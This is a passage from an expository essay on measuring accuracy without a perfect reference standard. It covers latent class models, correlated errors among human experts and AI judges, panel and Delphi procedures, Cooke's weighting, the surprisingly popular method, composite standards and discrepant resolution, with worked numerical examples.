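Hui and Walter could check part of the result against 362 patients whose tuberculosis had been confirmed by laboratory culture. The Mantoux test missed 3.0% of them and the Tine test 3.3%, close to the estimates of 3.4% and 3.1%. This is encouraging, though it checks only the estimates of missed cases, not those of false alarms. Hui and Walter also say it is reasonable to assume independent errors for tests with unrelated bases, such as an X-ray and a blood test, but two skin tests don't fit that description very well.

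The error rates may also differ between the groups. Walter and Irwig describe a study of schistosomiasis, a parasitic disease, whose author expected infections to be heavier, and therefore easier to detect, where the disease was common. The same problem could arise with two AI judges as the tests and the outputs of two AI agents as the groups. According to *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026), a judge's error rates can depend on the records of agents' actions that it reads, so evaluators generally can't assume that error rates measured on one agent apply to another.

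### Cultural consensus theory

Anthropologists have a similar problem when they ask members of a culture about it, because those members are the only source of the answers. Romney, Weller and Batchelder proposed a solution in *Culture as Consensus* (1986), and Batchelder and Romney developed the mathematics in *Test Theory Without an Answer Key* (1988).

In their model, an informant knows the answer to a question with probability D, called the informant's competence, and otherwise guesses. With two possible answers and unbiased guessing, the probability of a correct answer is a = D + (1 − D)/2, so D = 2a − 1. The three-rater equation then becomes c12 = D1 × D2. With ten informants there are 45 such equations for ten unknowns, and a statistical method called factor analysis finds the competences that fit them best. Weighting the informants' answers by competence then gives the estimated answer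 key.

The theory assumes that all the informants draw on one shared answer key, that they answer independently given that key, and that each informant's competence is the same on every question. Researchers can partly check the first assumption, because if the informants come from two groups with different beliefs, a single set of competences will usually fit their pattern of agreement badly. Romney and colleagues found that women in Guatemala largely shared a set of beliefs about which illnesses were contagious, but much less so about which needed "hot" or "cold" remedies.

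For an anthropologist, the culturally correct answer is whatever the informants share, even if they all believe an illness is contagious when it isn't. An informant who knew better than her neighbours would get a lower competence score. That is the right result for a study of local beliefs, but it would be a serious error when evaluating a medical system.

### When raters share their errors

Suppose raters 1 and 2 are each right 80% of the time but always give the same answer, while rater 3 is independent and right 90% of the time. Raters 1 and 2 agree on 100% of the questions, and each agrees with rater 3 on 74%. So c12 = 1 and c13 = c23 = 0.48. The three-rater formula gives

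(2a1 − 1)² = 1 × 0.48 / 0.48 = 1

(2a3 − 1)² = 0.48 × 0.48 / 1 = 0.23.

The two copiers therefore appear to be right 100% of the time, and the best rater only 74%.

The ranking can be wrong with much less copying than this. If raters 1 and 2 made independent errors, each would share 20% of their mistakes with the other. The formula ranks them above rater 3 once they share more than 35%, a correlation of about 0.19 between their errors.

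The thesis *Latent Class Analysis of Diagnostic Tests* also finds, more generally, that latent class models underestimate the error rates of raters who share errors and overestimate those of independent raters in the same group. According to the thesis, the methods are most dangerous when a disease is rare and false alarms are common, as in many screening programmes.

No statistical test could detect the copying in this example if half of the correct answers are "yes". Two copiers with 80% accuracy and an independent rater with 90% would then produce every pattern of answers exactly as often as two perfect raters and an independent rater with 74%. An evaluator would need some other reason to suspect copying, such as knowing that two of the raters trained together.

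### Checking the independence assumption

With three raters, the model has as many unknowns as there are free frequencies, so it can usually reproduce the data exactly whether or not the errors are independent. When a fourth rater is added, the free frequencies outnumber the unknowns by six, so evaluators can compare the observed patterns with those the model predicts. A poor fit suggests that some errors are dependent.

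A good fit is weaker evidence that the raters are independent. Van Smeden, Oberski and colleagues (2016), in *Problems in detecting misfit of latent class models in diagnostic research*, simulated studies based on three real examples and found that, at sample sizes typical of diagnostic research, the usual tests often missed dependence large enough to matter. *The Expected Parameter Change (EPC) for Local Dependence Assessment in Binary Data* (2018) proposes a measure of the size of the dependence, since a significance test can miss a large dependence in a small sample or flag a trivial one in a large sample.

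Different assumptions about dependence can also fit the data equally well but give different accuracy estimates. *The cost of not having a perfect reference in diagnostic accuracy studies* (Subtil, Oliveira and Pacheco, 2016) cites this result from Albert and Dodd.

*Different latent class models were used and evaluated for assessing the accuracy* (Asselineau, Paye and colleagues, 2018) is an example of a careful analysis. It covers five tests for campylobacter, a bacterium that causes diarrhoea, in 623 patients. One was the usual reference standard, growing the bacteria from a stool sample, which misses some infections because the bacteria are fragile. Another detected the bacteria's DNA. The other three all detected campylobacter antigens, molecules to which antibodies bind, so they might well make the same mistakes.

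The researchers compared three models. The first assumed independent errors, the second assumed a source of error shared by all five tests, and the third assumed one shared by only the three antigen tests. All five tests were positive for 41 patients. The first model predicted 34.2 such patients, the second 42.4 and the third 40.2. The overall tests of fit rejected the first two models and narrowly failed to reject the third. Separate checks on pairs of tests still found signs of dependence in two pairs.

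| | Culture as reference standard | Model with dependent antigen tests |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | 9.0% | 10.5% |
| Sensitivity of culture | 100% (by assumption) | 82.1% |

Under the chosen model, two of the antigen tests had sensitivities and specificities above 97%. When culture was the reference standard, all four of the other tests looked less accurate. Asselineau and colleagues also removed each antigen test in turn, in case the three together outweighed the other two tests, and the estimates barely changed. Their simulations suggest that the overall tests of fit would have detected dependence of this kind 87 to 95% of the time, so such tests aren't always weak. But only 17 of the 32 possible patterns of results occurred, and the standard formulas for the tests of fit were unreliable with so little data, so the researchers had to simulate the correct thresholds.

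### Panels of AI judges

AI judges provide a useful test of the independence assumption, because researchers can have them rate items that people have already labelled.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine language models from seven families pairs of sentences and asked whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The reference standard was the majority answer of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. A standard formula converts this into the number of independent votes that k judges are worth when the average correlation is r:

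k / (1 + (k − 1) × r) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) = 2.2.

No number of such judges would be worth more than 1/0.39, or about 2.6, independent votes. The panel's majority was right on 72.0% of the items, while nine independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent.

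The Dawid-Skene algorithm did not solve this. It got 70.7% of these items right, slightly worse than a simple majority vote. On another dataset it did slightly better than the majority vote (89.5% against 88.7%). Kohli concludes that the problem lies in the judges, not in how their answers are combined. Some of the judges' "errors" may be reasonable readings, since the sample deliberately included many items on which people disagreed. But even on items where at least 80% of people gave the same answer, the nine judges were equivalent to only 2.7 independent votes.

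Asking one model the same question repeatedly is even worse. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, Zhang and Martinez (2025) had seven models judge whether answers to reasoning questions were correct, ten times per item with three prompts. On the benchmark subset with equal numbers of correct and incorrect answers, ten ratings were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones.

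They then fitted a latent class model that assumed independent errors, and compared its estimates with human labels. It underestimated the models' total error rate (false acceptances plus false rejections) in all 42 settings, typically by 31 percentage points. When a model gives the same wrong answer ten times, the latent class model counts the repeated answers as independent agreement, so the estimated error rates fall towards zero.

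With a single added parameter for the correlation, the model's 95% interval for the false-acceptance rate on the balanced items contained the value from the human labels in 19 of 21 settings, compared with none before. However, the average interval widened from four percentage points to 53, which reflects the uncertainty better but is not very informative. In simulations with correlations of 0.75 and 0.90, the improved model still underestimated the total error rate by about 10 and 19 percentage points, respectively.

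### Whether the hidden variable is the correct answer

A latent class model finds a hidden category that explains why the raters agree. The usual objection is that this category is whatever the raters have in common, which may not be the target. Asselineau and colleagues acknowledge that it may be a related but different condition. They think the method makes most sense for infections, where the condition is clearly defined and the tests detect the microbe or parts of it. In *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty*, Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter (2024) call their model's output "consensus categories", which seems a good name.

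Suppose three dentists check the same X-rays for inflammation at the tips of tooth roots, and only 27% of the diseased sites are visible, as in the cadaver study. Each dentist independently recognises 90% of the visible sites and reports no others. A latent class model will fit their answers perfectly and estimate each dentist's sensitivity at 90%, but their real sensitivity is 0.90 × 0.27, or 24%. The model's hidden category is "visible on the X-ray", and the dentists' errors are independent within it, so adding dentists or using a better test of fit would not reveal the problem.

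One approach is to model the dependence between raters. *CARE* (2026) adds hidden variables for influences that AI judges share, such as a preference for longer answers, and reports more accurate combined scores than simpler methods. Han and colleagues add the difficulty of each item, since a hard case can mislead every rater. *AGORA* (2026) addresses cases where quality varies continuously, as it does for many borderline cases. The Dawid-Skene categories don't fit such cases, and collecting more items doesn't eliminate the resulting loss of accuracy.

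Richer models need more data. Zhang and Martinez prove that with four ratings per item, two different solutions can sometimes fit the data, even though their model has as many free frequencies as unknowns. Five ratings are almost always enough. Modelling the dependence between raters also can't recover information that none of them had, such as the lesions that the X-ray didn't show.

For that, evaluators need a different kind of source, such as a three-dimensional scan. But if they add the scan as a fourth rater and assume independent errors, the dentists will outvote it, and its correct findings will look like false alarms. This happened to the 90% accurate rater in the copying example. The model has to allow for errors that the dentists share, and evaluators may need outside evidence of the scan's accuracy.

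A few known answers can help too. For AI judges that were barely better than chance, Zhang and Martinez found that labelling 5% of the items reduced the average error in the estimated prevalence from 29 percentage points to three. They chose the labelled items in proportion to the true answers, which a real evaluator couldn't do, so the real benefit would probably be smaller. The labels also didn't help decide which of the remaining items were correct.

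Finally, evaluators can report the results under several assumptions. The raters who agreed on 74%, 66% and 62% of the questions had accuracies of 90%, 80% and 70% if their errors were independent. If raters 1 and 2 share some errors, the same agreements imply different accuracies:

| Correlation between the errors of raters 1 and 2 | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 80% | 70% |
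| 0.19 | 85% | 76% | 73% |
| 0.32 | 78% | 71% | 78% |

All three rows fit the agreement rates exactly. A correlation of 0.32, lower than the average correlation between Kohli's AI judges, is enough to move rater 3 from last place to a tie for first. An evaluator who published only the first row would be reporting a result that depends on the independence assumption as much as on the data.

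## Building a better standard from panels, discussion and weighting

After experts have answered, statistical models can estimate how often they are wrong. Evaluators can also try to get better answers in the first place by consulting more experts, letting them talk to one another, or giving more weight to the best ones.

### Condorcet's theorem and its limit

The argument for asking more experts goes back to a 1785 theorem by the French mathematician Condorcet. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) presents it, the theorem assumes that a question has two possible answers, that each voter is right with the same probability, which is above one half, and that the voters' errors are independent. Under these assumptions, as an odd-numbered group grows, the probability that its majority is right increases and approaches 100%.

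If five experts are each right 80% of the time, the probability that at least three of them are right is

10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 0.8⁵ = 0.94.

The theorem also implies that larger panels do worse when each expert is more often wrong than right. If experts are right only 40% of the time on some difficult kind of case, a majority vote of five is right 32% of the time and a majority vote of 21 only 17%.

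Now suppose that 10% of cases contain a feature that misleads all five experts, such as a fold of skin on a chest X-ray that looks like the edge of a collapsed lung. If each expert is still 80% accurate overall, each must be right on eight ninths of the other cases. If their errors on those cases are independent, the majority is right on 98.8% of them. The majority is always wrong on the misleading cases, so its overall accuracy is 0.9 × 0.988 = 0.89.

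| Experts | Majority right, independent errors | Majority right, shared error on 10% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% |
| 3 | 90% | 87% |
| 5 | 94% | 89% |
| 9 | 98% | 89.9% |
| 21 | 99.9% | 90% |

No panel of any size can exceed 90% in the last column. An evaluator who tested the experts one at a time wouldn't notice the difference between the two columns, because each expert is right 80% of the time in both.

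Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, prove a general version of this limit. In their model, jurors see evidence but not the truth itself, and each juror is more likely than not to interpret the evidence as an ideal observer would. A larger jury gets closer to the ideal interpretation, but that interpretation is wrong if the evidence is misleading, as when the wind blows an innocent person's hair to a crime scene. As the jury grows, the majority's accuracy therefore approaches the probability that the evidence is not misleading. Depending on how much certainty a court demands, even a unanimous jury of unlimited size may be unable to establish guilt beyond reasonable doubt.

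Keeping the experts apart doesn't remove this limit. A secret ballot stops voters from influencing one another, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that their votes will still be correlated if they saw the same evidence, learned the same methods or sat in the same noisy room.

A simulation suggests that the evidence experts see can matter much more than the number of experts. *Drivers of bias in diagnostic test accuracy estimates when using expert panels* (2025) simulated panels of two, three or ten experts who diagnosed patients from the results of four imperfect tests. It then used their diagnoses to score a fifth test, whose true sensitivity was 80%. The average squared error in the measured sensitivity was 0.007 for all three panel sizes, but making the four tests more accurate brought the measurements closer to the true value. When the four tests had a sensitivity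 and specificity of 70%, the fifth test's measured sensitivity ranged from 48.5% to 73.4% across scenarios. When they had 80%, it ranged from 60.1% to 77.4%. An evaluator with a limited budget might therefore do better to buy another scan of each patient than to hire a fourth radiologist.

Real panels show a similar pattern, at least for consistency. In *Expert panel diagnosis demonstrated high reproducibility as reference standard in infectious diseases*, Van Houten, Naaktgeboren and colleagues (2019) found that three experts diagnosed feverish children more reproducibly than one, but that adding more experts had no major advantage.

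Choosing more varied experts should help more than adding experts of the same kind, but it is hard to predict which experts will make different mistakes. When Kohli kept only the best AI judge from each of seven model families, the panel went from being equivalent to 2.2 independent votes to 1.9, because the best judges tended to fail on the same hard items. The three pairs with the most strongly correlated errors each paired judges from different companies. Removing one judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, raised the accuracy of the majority vote by 1.3 percentage points. Labels from ten people were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes on the same kinds of questions, although Kohli had to simulate those ten by drawing from the pooled answers of 100.

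### How panels reach a decision

*Use of Expert Panels to Define the Reference Standard in Diagnostic Research* (Bertens, Broekhuizen and colleagues, 2013) reviewed 81 medical studies that had used a panel. Of the 63 that reported the panel's size, 29 had only two members and 18 had three. A two-member panel can't settle a disagreement by majority vote, yet only 29 of the 81 studies explained how they handled disagreements. Most panels worked from written summaries, and only nine studies showed them original material such as X-ray images. Overall, 83% of the studies left out information needed to repeat the procedure, such as who was on the panel, what they saw or how they decided.

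A later review, *Expert panel as reference standard procedure in diagnostic accuracy studies*, appeared in the journal Diagnostic and Prognostic Research in May 2025. It covers 318 studies from 2012 to 2022, 31% of which tested software such as AI. Three was now the most common panel size, and the reviewers sorted the procedures into four types:

| Procedure | How it works | Share of studies |
|---|---|---|
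| Independent | Experts judge alone, and a rule such as majority vote combines their answers | 33% |
| Consensus | Experts discuss every case and try to agree | 27% |
| Staged | Experts judge alone, then discuss only the cases on which they differ | 11% |
| Tiebreaker | Experts judge alone, and another expert decides the cases on which they differ | 8% |
| Unclear or not reported | – | 21% |

Independent votes are easy to collect, and they leave a record of how often the experts disagreed. But voting can't correct an oversight by the majority. Two of the three specialists on Elmore and colleagues' panel at first overlooked a tiny invasive cancer. A vote would have missed it, but the third specialist could show them the spot when they met.

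Discussion works well in a case like this because the others can check what one expert has noticed. When no one has specific evidence to show the others, the group may follow its most senior or most confident member. Bertens and colleagues note that members can influence each other for better or worse, and say more research is needed to show whether meetings or separate judgements produce better diagnoses.

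The staged procedure saves time because the panel discusses only the cases on which its members disagree, but this means that unanimous mistakes go undiscussed. Bertens, van Mourik and colleagues (2015) compared three ways for a panel to decide and concluded, in the words of their title, that staged decision making was "an attractive alternative to a plenary approach". Suppose three experts are each right 80% of the time and a discussion always finds the correct answer. If their errors are independent, they disagree on 48% of cases, and after discussing these the panel is right 99.2% of the time. If each expert is still right 80% of the time but a misleading feature deceives all three on 10% of cases, they disagree on only 27%, and the panel is right 89.9% of the time after discussion. The shared error makes the procedure look more efficient because there are fewer cases to discuss. Evaluators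 could guard against this by having the panel also discuss a random sample of the unanimous cases.

Some studies drop the cases on which experts disagree. The 2025 review strongly recommends against this, because removing the hard cases inflates a system's measured accuracy.

#### Delphi rounds

Researchers at the RAND Corporation developed the Delphi method in the 1950s to get the benefits of discussion without the social pressure. Experts answer separately, a facilitator sends everyone an anonymous summary of the answers and the reasons for them, and the experts may then revise their own. The rounds continue until the answers stop changing much or the organisers end the process. As in the blind panel test of 1997, anonymity makes it easier for experts to change their minds. It also means that they can't tell whether an argument came from a junior doctor. But an expert who sees that everyone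 else disagrees may give in without having learned anything, so the answers can converge on a mistake.

In *Optimizing the use of expert panel reference diagnoses in diagnostic studies*, Handels, Wolfs and colleagues (2014) tested what they call an adjusted Delphi method, though it is closer to the staged procedure. Three experts separately assessed 11 patients with suspected dementia or a related disorder, using two years of follow-up. They then met to discuss the cases they disagreed on, and a facilitator made sure everyone could speak.

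| | Before the meeting | After the meeting |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement on the syndrome | 55% | 100% |
| Agreement on the cause | 64% | 91% |
| Agreement on the course of the disease | 36% | 91% |
| Average agreement | 52% | 94% |
| Average confidence | 85% | 85% |

The experts agreed much more after the meeting but were no more confident. Some of them may have given way without being persuaded, or they may have been too sure at first and the meeting gave them better reasons for the same confidence. The study can't distinguish these explanations because nobody knew the correct diagnoses.

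Some of the new agreement also came from settling definitions. The experts discussed how much a patient had to get worse to count as having declined, which clarified a vague boundary but revealed nothing new about the patient. For a patient with both Alzheimer's disease and vascular damage, either diagnosis counted, which made it easier to agree on the cause. Such definitions are useful, but it's better to settle them before anyone has seen the cases.

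#### Recording doubt

A panel's final yes or no does not record how sure its members were. Suppose 100 patients have identical test results, and a well-informed panel gives each of them a 60% chance of having the disease. If the panel must answer yes or no, it will call all 100 sick. A system that uses other information to correctly identify the 40 healthy patients will then be marked wrong on all 40. *Forcing dichotomous disease classification from reference standards leads to bias* (2019) confirmed in a simulation that forced choices distort a test's measured accuracy when the panel is uncertain.

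If the panel reports 60% instead, the evaluator still doesn't know which patients are healthy, but knows that about 40 of the labels would be wrong. Only about 5% of the studies in the 2025 review asked experts how certain they were, and some of those used the answers to exclude patients whose diagnosis was uncertain. *The LEADING guideline* now sets standards for reporting how experts reach such diagnoses, because existing guidelines for diagnostic studies didn't cover this adequately.

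### Two panels judging the same patients

If a panel's diagnosis depended only on the patient, a second panel would give the same one. Smith, Takwoingi and colleagues (2018), in *Eustachian tube dysfunction*, could check this because 20 of their 116 patients went to two panels instead of one. The Eustachian tube connects the middle ear to the back of the nose, and it can open too little (the obstructive form) or too much (the patulous form). Neither form has an accepted reference standard, so they recruited six international experts and divided them into two panels of three. Each panel used the staged procedure and took a majority vote if discussion failed.

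The panels agreed on 15 of the 20, with a kappa of 0.55. The sample is small, so the 95% interval for kappa is wide, from 0.21 to 0.89. Still, if each patient has one correct diagnosis, at most one panel can have been right about each of the other five. The two panels' average accuracy on these patients was therefore at most 35/40, or 87.5%, and may have been much lower. Rules agreed in advance settled three of the five conflicts, for example by preferring a diagnosis that all three experts had made before any discussion. The other two patients remained indeterminate, and Smith and colleagues left them out of the analysis.

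The panels' diagnoses were correlated with patients' answers to symptom questionnaires, but not significantly with most of the physical tests of whether the tube opens. Comparing the panels with each other couldn't reveal this. The experts had seen the patients' histories but, with one exception, none of those test results. So either the tests are poor or the experts were diagnosing symptoms rather than a faulty tube. According to a statistical model of all the results, the panels recognised 79% of obstructive cases and cleared just under 70% of the other patients. This estimate depends on the errors being independent, but it is a reason not to assume that the panels were right and the tests wrong.

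### When the panel sees the system's answer

Evaluators must decide whether the panel may see the output of the system under test. If the panel sees it, the output can influence the standard used to judge the system, which raises the system's score. Medical researchers call this incorporation bias.

Suppose a system and a panel are each right on 80% of yes-or-no cases and make independent errors. They agree on 68% of cases. On another 16% only the system is right, and on the remaining 16% only the panel is. Now the panel sees the system's answers and switches to them in half of the disagreements. There are at least two ways this could happen:

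| | Panel's accuracy | Agreement with the system |
|---|---|---|
| Panel doesn't see the system's answers | 80% | 68% |
| Panel sees them and switches in half of the disagreements at random | 80% | 84% |
| Panel sees them and switches only when the system is right | 96% | 84% |

In the second row the panel learns nothing, yet the system's apparent accuracy rises by 16 percentage points. In the third row the panel becomes an excellent standard. The system scores 84% in both rows, so we can't tell from the score alone whether the panel was gullible or well advised.

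Some researchers show the panel everything, for the reason in the third row. Withholding a useful result may lead the experts to misdiagnose patients they would otherwise have diagnosed correctly. Bertens and colleagues found 53 studies that reported what the panel saw. In 23, the panel didn't see the result of the test under study, and in 21 it saw all the available information. In the 2025 review, 18% of studies showed the panel the result of the test under study. That review recommends withholding it unless there is a good reason not to, and Stahlmann, Reitsma and Zapf (2023), in *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies*, say that panels must be blinded to it.

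In *Hydration Status in Geriatric Patients*, two experts decided whether older patients were properly hydrated, and they could see the results of the methods under test, including ultrasound of a large vein and the moisture of the armpit. The researchers acknowledge that their figures may therefore reflect each method's influence on the experts instead of its accuracy. They defend the design by arguing that every piece of information mattered for the diagnosis. Even if that's true, the study can't show how well any of the methods works.

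Evaluators can also withhold part of the record. In *Taking a closer look*, a trial of an urgent care app, a committee of general practitioners saw examination findings and the medical history the app had collected. The committee did not see the treating physicians' diagnoses or know which patients were in the group using the app.

Staged unblinding is more informative. The panel decides first without the system's answer and then again with it, so the evaluator can report both scores, 68% and 84% in the example, and examine the cases on which the panel changed its mind. Only two of the 81 studies that Bertens and colleagues reviewed used this method. It takes more of the experts' time, and *METRIC (MREnterography or ulTRasound in Crohn's disease)*, the plan for a large study of bowel scans, rejects it as impractical for a study that large.

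The 1997 panel test already includes a version of this, because its experts answer each case themselves before they rate the system's answer.

### Cooke's method

An evaluator can test experts first and weight their judgments by the results. Roger Cooke, a mathematician then at Delft University of Technology, described the best-known way to do this in *Experts in Uncertainty* (1991). His method is for estimating uncertain quantities, such as how many people a flood would displace. Experts answer the questions of interest along with calibration questions, whose answers the analyst knows but the experts don't.

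For each quantity, an expert gives three numbers: one that the true value has a 5% chance of falling below, one with a 50% chance and one with a 95% chance. These divide the possible values into four ranges, and the expert's stated probabilities that the true value lies in them are p = (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05). The scoring then works as follows:

1. **Calibration.** Count how often the true answers to the N calibration questions fell into each range, and call these shares s. Their distance from the stated probabilities is I(s, p) = Σ s_i × ln(s_i / p_i). The calibration score is the probability that an expert whose stated probabilities were right would have a distance at least this large by chance. To find it, the analyst compares 2N × I(s, p) with a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom.
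2. **Information.** Measure how concentrated the expert's estimates are compared with spreading the probability evenly over all plausible values. If r_i is the width of range i as a share of the whole span, the score for one question is Σ p_i × ln(p_i / r_i). Average this over the questions.
3. **Weight.** Multiply the two scores, and give no weight to experts whose calibration score is below a cutoff. Scale the remaining weights so that they add up to 1, and use them to average the experts' probability distributions for the questions of interest.

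Suppose three experts answer ten calibration questions whose plausible values run from 0 to 100, and each expert's ranges have the same widths on every question. The table shows a typical set of estimates from each expert, and the cutoff is 0.05.

| | 5%, 50% and 95% estimates | True answers in the four ranges | Calibration | Information | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 30, 50, 70 | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.83 | 0.55 | 96% |
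| Expert B | 45, 50, 55 | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 0.002 | 1.76 | 0% |
| Expert C | 10, 50, 90 | 0, 5, 5, 0 | 0.55 | 0.04 | 4% |

Expert B's estimates look precise, but six of the ten true answers fell outside B's 90% intervals, when only one should have. The distance between the observed and expected proportions is 0.6 × ln(0.30/0.05) + 0.4 × ln(0.20/0.45) = 0.75, which gives a test statistic of 2 × 10 × 0.75 = 15. A well-calibrated expert would do this badly only about twice in a thousand tests, so B gets no weight. Expert C is reasonably well calibrated, but C's intervals cover most of the span and so give almost no information. Nearly all the weight goes to A, who is well calibrated and informative.

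The 1997 competence score would reward expert B for being sure, whereas here confidence counts in an expert's favour only if the answers justify it. An evaluator of a diagnostic system could do the same with cases where a biopsy has confirmed the diagnosis. Experts would give each case a probability, and the evaluator would check, for example, whether about 80% of the cases they rated at 80% were positive. But doctors mostly order biopsies for patients who already look ill, and an expert who does well on those cases may do worse on other patients.

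#### Whether it beats equal weights

In *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, Colson and Cooke (2017) examined 33 studies from 2006 to 2015. Cooke's method beat equal weights in all but one of them when the combined forecasts were scored on the same calibration questions that set the weights. This is weak evidence for the method, since the weights were chosen to do well on those questions.

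A fairer test sets the weights using some calibration questions and scores the forecasts on others. Clemen (2008), in *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, left out one question at a time and found that the method didn't consistently beat equal weights. Cooke replied that this check is biased against his method, because leaving out a question that an expert answered badly raises that expert's weight in the forecast for that question.

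Colson and Cooke therefore used 80% of the questions to set the weights, tested the forecasts on the rest, and averaged the results over every possible split. Cooke's method beat equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies. If it were no better than equal weights, it would win that many only about one time in a thousand.

Forecasts combined using Cooke's weights beat equally weighted ones on the product of calibration and information. They scored only about three quarters as high on calibration, but won because they were about twice as informative. Someone who wants narrow estimates may reasonably prefer Cooke's weights, while someone who mainly wants to avoid misjudging how uncertain things are could prefer equal weights.

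Weighting can't correct an error that all the experts share. Kohli weighted the nine AI judges by their accuracy on items with known answers, and the panel's accuracy rose only from 72.0% to 72.2%.

### The surprisingly popular answer

Sometimes a minority knows the answer and also knows that most people get it wrong. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, use this to find correct answers that a vote would reject. They ask people what the answer is and what share of others will give each answer, then choose the answer that is more popular than people predicted.

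A standard example is the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. The capital is Harrisburg, but Philadelphia is the state's largest city, so many people say yes. Suppose 60% say yes and predict on average that 80% will agree with them. The other 40% know the capital, or at least have doubts, but they expect others to make the usual mistake and predict that 67.5% will say yes. The average prediction is 0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 67.5% = 75%. Only 60% said yes, so "no" is the surprisingly popular answer, with 40% of the votes instead of the predicted 25%.

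The rule works under two conditions:

- People are more likely to give an answer when it is true than when it is false.
- They know how the votes would divide in each case, but not which case is real.

In the example, everyone knows that 90% would say yes if Philadelphia were the capital and 60% if it were not. Anyone who is unsure which is true will predict a share between 60% and 90%. The average prediction will therefore be above the real share if that share is 60%, and below it if it is 90%. Comparing the votes with the predictions shows which case is real, even though most people say yes in both.

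Prelec and colleagues tested the rule on state capitals, general knowledge, dermatologists' judgements of skin lesions and the prices of artworks. Overall, it made 21.3% fewer errors than majority voting. The advantage may be smaller elsewhere. In *Does the "surprisingly popular" method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?*, Rutchick and colleagues (2020) used it to predict sports results and an American election. When applied to the judgements of people who had proved to be experts, it did only slightly better than other methods.

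The rule is also less reliable with the small panels that are usual in medicine. If five people drawn from the Philadelphia example apply it, chance variation in who is on the panel leads to these results:

| | Majority vote is right | Surprisingly popular answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer is "no" (60% of people say yes) | 32% | 66% |
| Correct answer is "yes" (90% of people say yes) | 99% | 92% |

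The rule doubles the panel's accuracy when most people are wrong but lowers it by seven percentage points when most are right. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how often the majority is wrong, which the evaluator usually doesn't know.

Real people may also predict badly. If 90% give the correct answer but on average they expect 95% to do so, the rule chooses the wrong one. If every expert holds the same false belief and expects the others to hold it too, the votes match the predictions and nothing is surprisingly popular. The rule can help only if some experts know better or at least have doubts.

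### Combining tests by a fixed rule

A composite reference standard replaces the experts' judgement with a fixed rule for combining several imperfect tests. For example, investigators might count a patient as infected if either a culture or a DNA test is positive. Bertens and colleagues point out that such a rule is transparent and treats every patient the same way, which panels don't always do. But it can use only a few tests, whereas an expert can interpret each result alongside everything else known about the patient.

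*Bias due to composite reference standards in diagnostic accuracy studies* (Schiller, van Smeden and colleagues, 2015) analyses the common rule that one positive test is enough to classify a patient as having the disease. Under this rule, each additional test raises the standard's sensitivity by catching some sick patients whom the others missed and, unless its own specificity is perfect, lowers the standard's specificity by adding false alarms.

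Suppose each component test has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%, and 10% of patients are sick. The system under test has a sensitivity and specificity of 90% each, and all errors are independent.

| Patient counts as sick if | Standard's sensitivity | Standard's specificity | System's apparent sensitivity | System's apparent specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The only test is positive | 80% | 95% | 61% | 88% |
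| Either of two tests is positive | 96% | 90% | 52% | 90% |
| Any of three tests is positive | 99% | 86% | 45% | 90% |
| At least two of three tests are positive | 90% | 99% | 85% | 89% |

With the "any positive" rule, running more tests makes the system look worse, because healthy patients with a false alarm make up a growing share of those counted as sick. Requiring two positive tests out of three works much better here. This is Condorcet's majority vote again, with tests in place of jurors, and it is likewise less reliable when errors are correlated. If all three tests look for the same molecule, for example, they may all react to the same harmless substance.

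Schiller and colleagues also warn that a system's accuracy can look too high if its errors depend on those of the composite standard. In the extreme case, the system is itself one of the standard's components. Under the "any positive" rule, every patient it flags then counts as sick, so its apparent specificity is 100% however many healthy patients it flags.

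## Systems that may be right where the experts are wrong

Voting, discussion and weighting can make better use of what a panel knows, but they can't supply an answer that none of its members has. Jantke and colleagues accepted this limit in 1997. They held that passing the blind test certifies a system's validity "at least up to the competence of the examining experts", and suggested that this may be the crucial limitation of their approach.

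The 1997 report excuses a chess program for missing a good move that no expert knows, but it also notes that programs can try moves no human has tried and may occasionally discover a good one. If a program plays its discovery in the blind test and three experts confidently mark it as incorrect, the program's local validity for that position is 0, the same as for a blunder. Two months after the report appeared, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a match. The leading chess programs now play far better than any human, so when one disagrees with a panel of grandmasters, the grandmasters are probably wrong.

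### Rechecking only the disagreements

An evaluator who suspects that the experts are sometimes wrong will naturally recheck the cases where the system disagrees with them. In the earlier example of 1,000 cases, the experts are right about 90%, the system is right about 95%, and their errors are independent, so they disagree on 140 cases and the system scores 86% against the experts' answers. If a perfect but expensive method then settles those 140 cases, the system is right on 95 of them. Adding the 860 agreements gives 955 apparently correct answers, or 95.5%.

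The system's real accuracy is 95%. The five extra answers are mistakes it shares with the experts, which nobody examines because the system and the experts agreed. Reviewing only the disagreements is called discrepant resolution. The FDA advises against it, and it can only raise the system's score.

An excess of half a percentage point is small compared with the original score's error, which was nine points too low. But the excess equals the share of cases that the system and the experts both get wrong, so it grows when they share more of their errors. In the next table, the experts are still right on 90% of cases and the system on 95%.

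| System's 50 errors that the experts share | Disagreements to recheck | Accuracy after rechecking |
|---|---|---|
| 5 (independent errors) | 140 | 95.5% |
| 25 | 100 | 97.5% |
| 45 | 60 | 99.5% |

This can also rank systems in the wrong order. A second system that is right on only 92% of cases but shares 70 of its 80 errors with the experts would score 99% after rechecking, beating the first system's 95.5%. A network trained on labels from similar experts could easily share their errors in this way.

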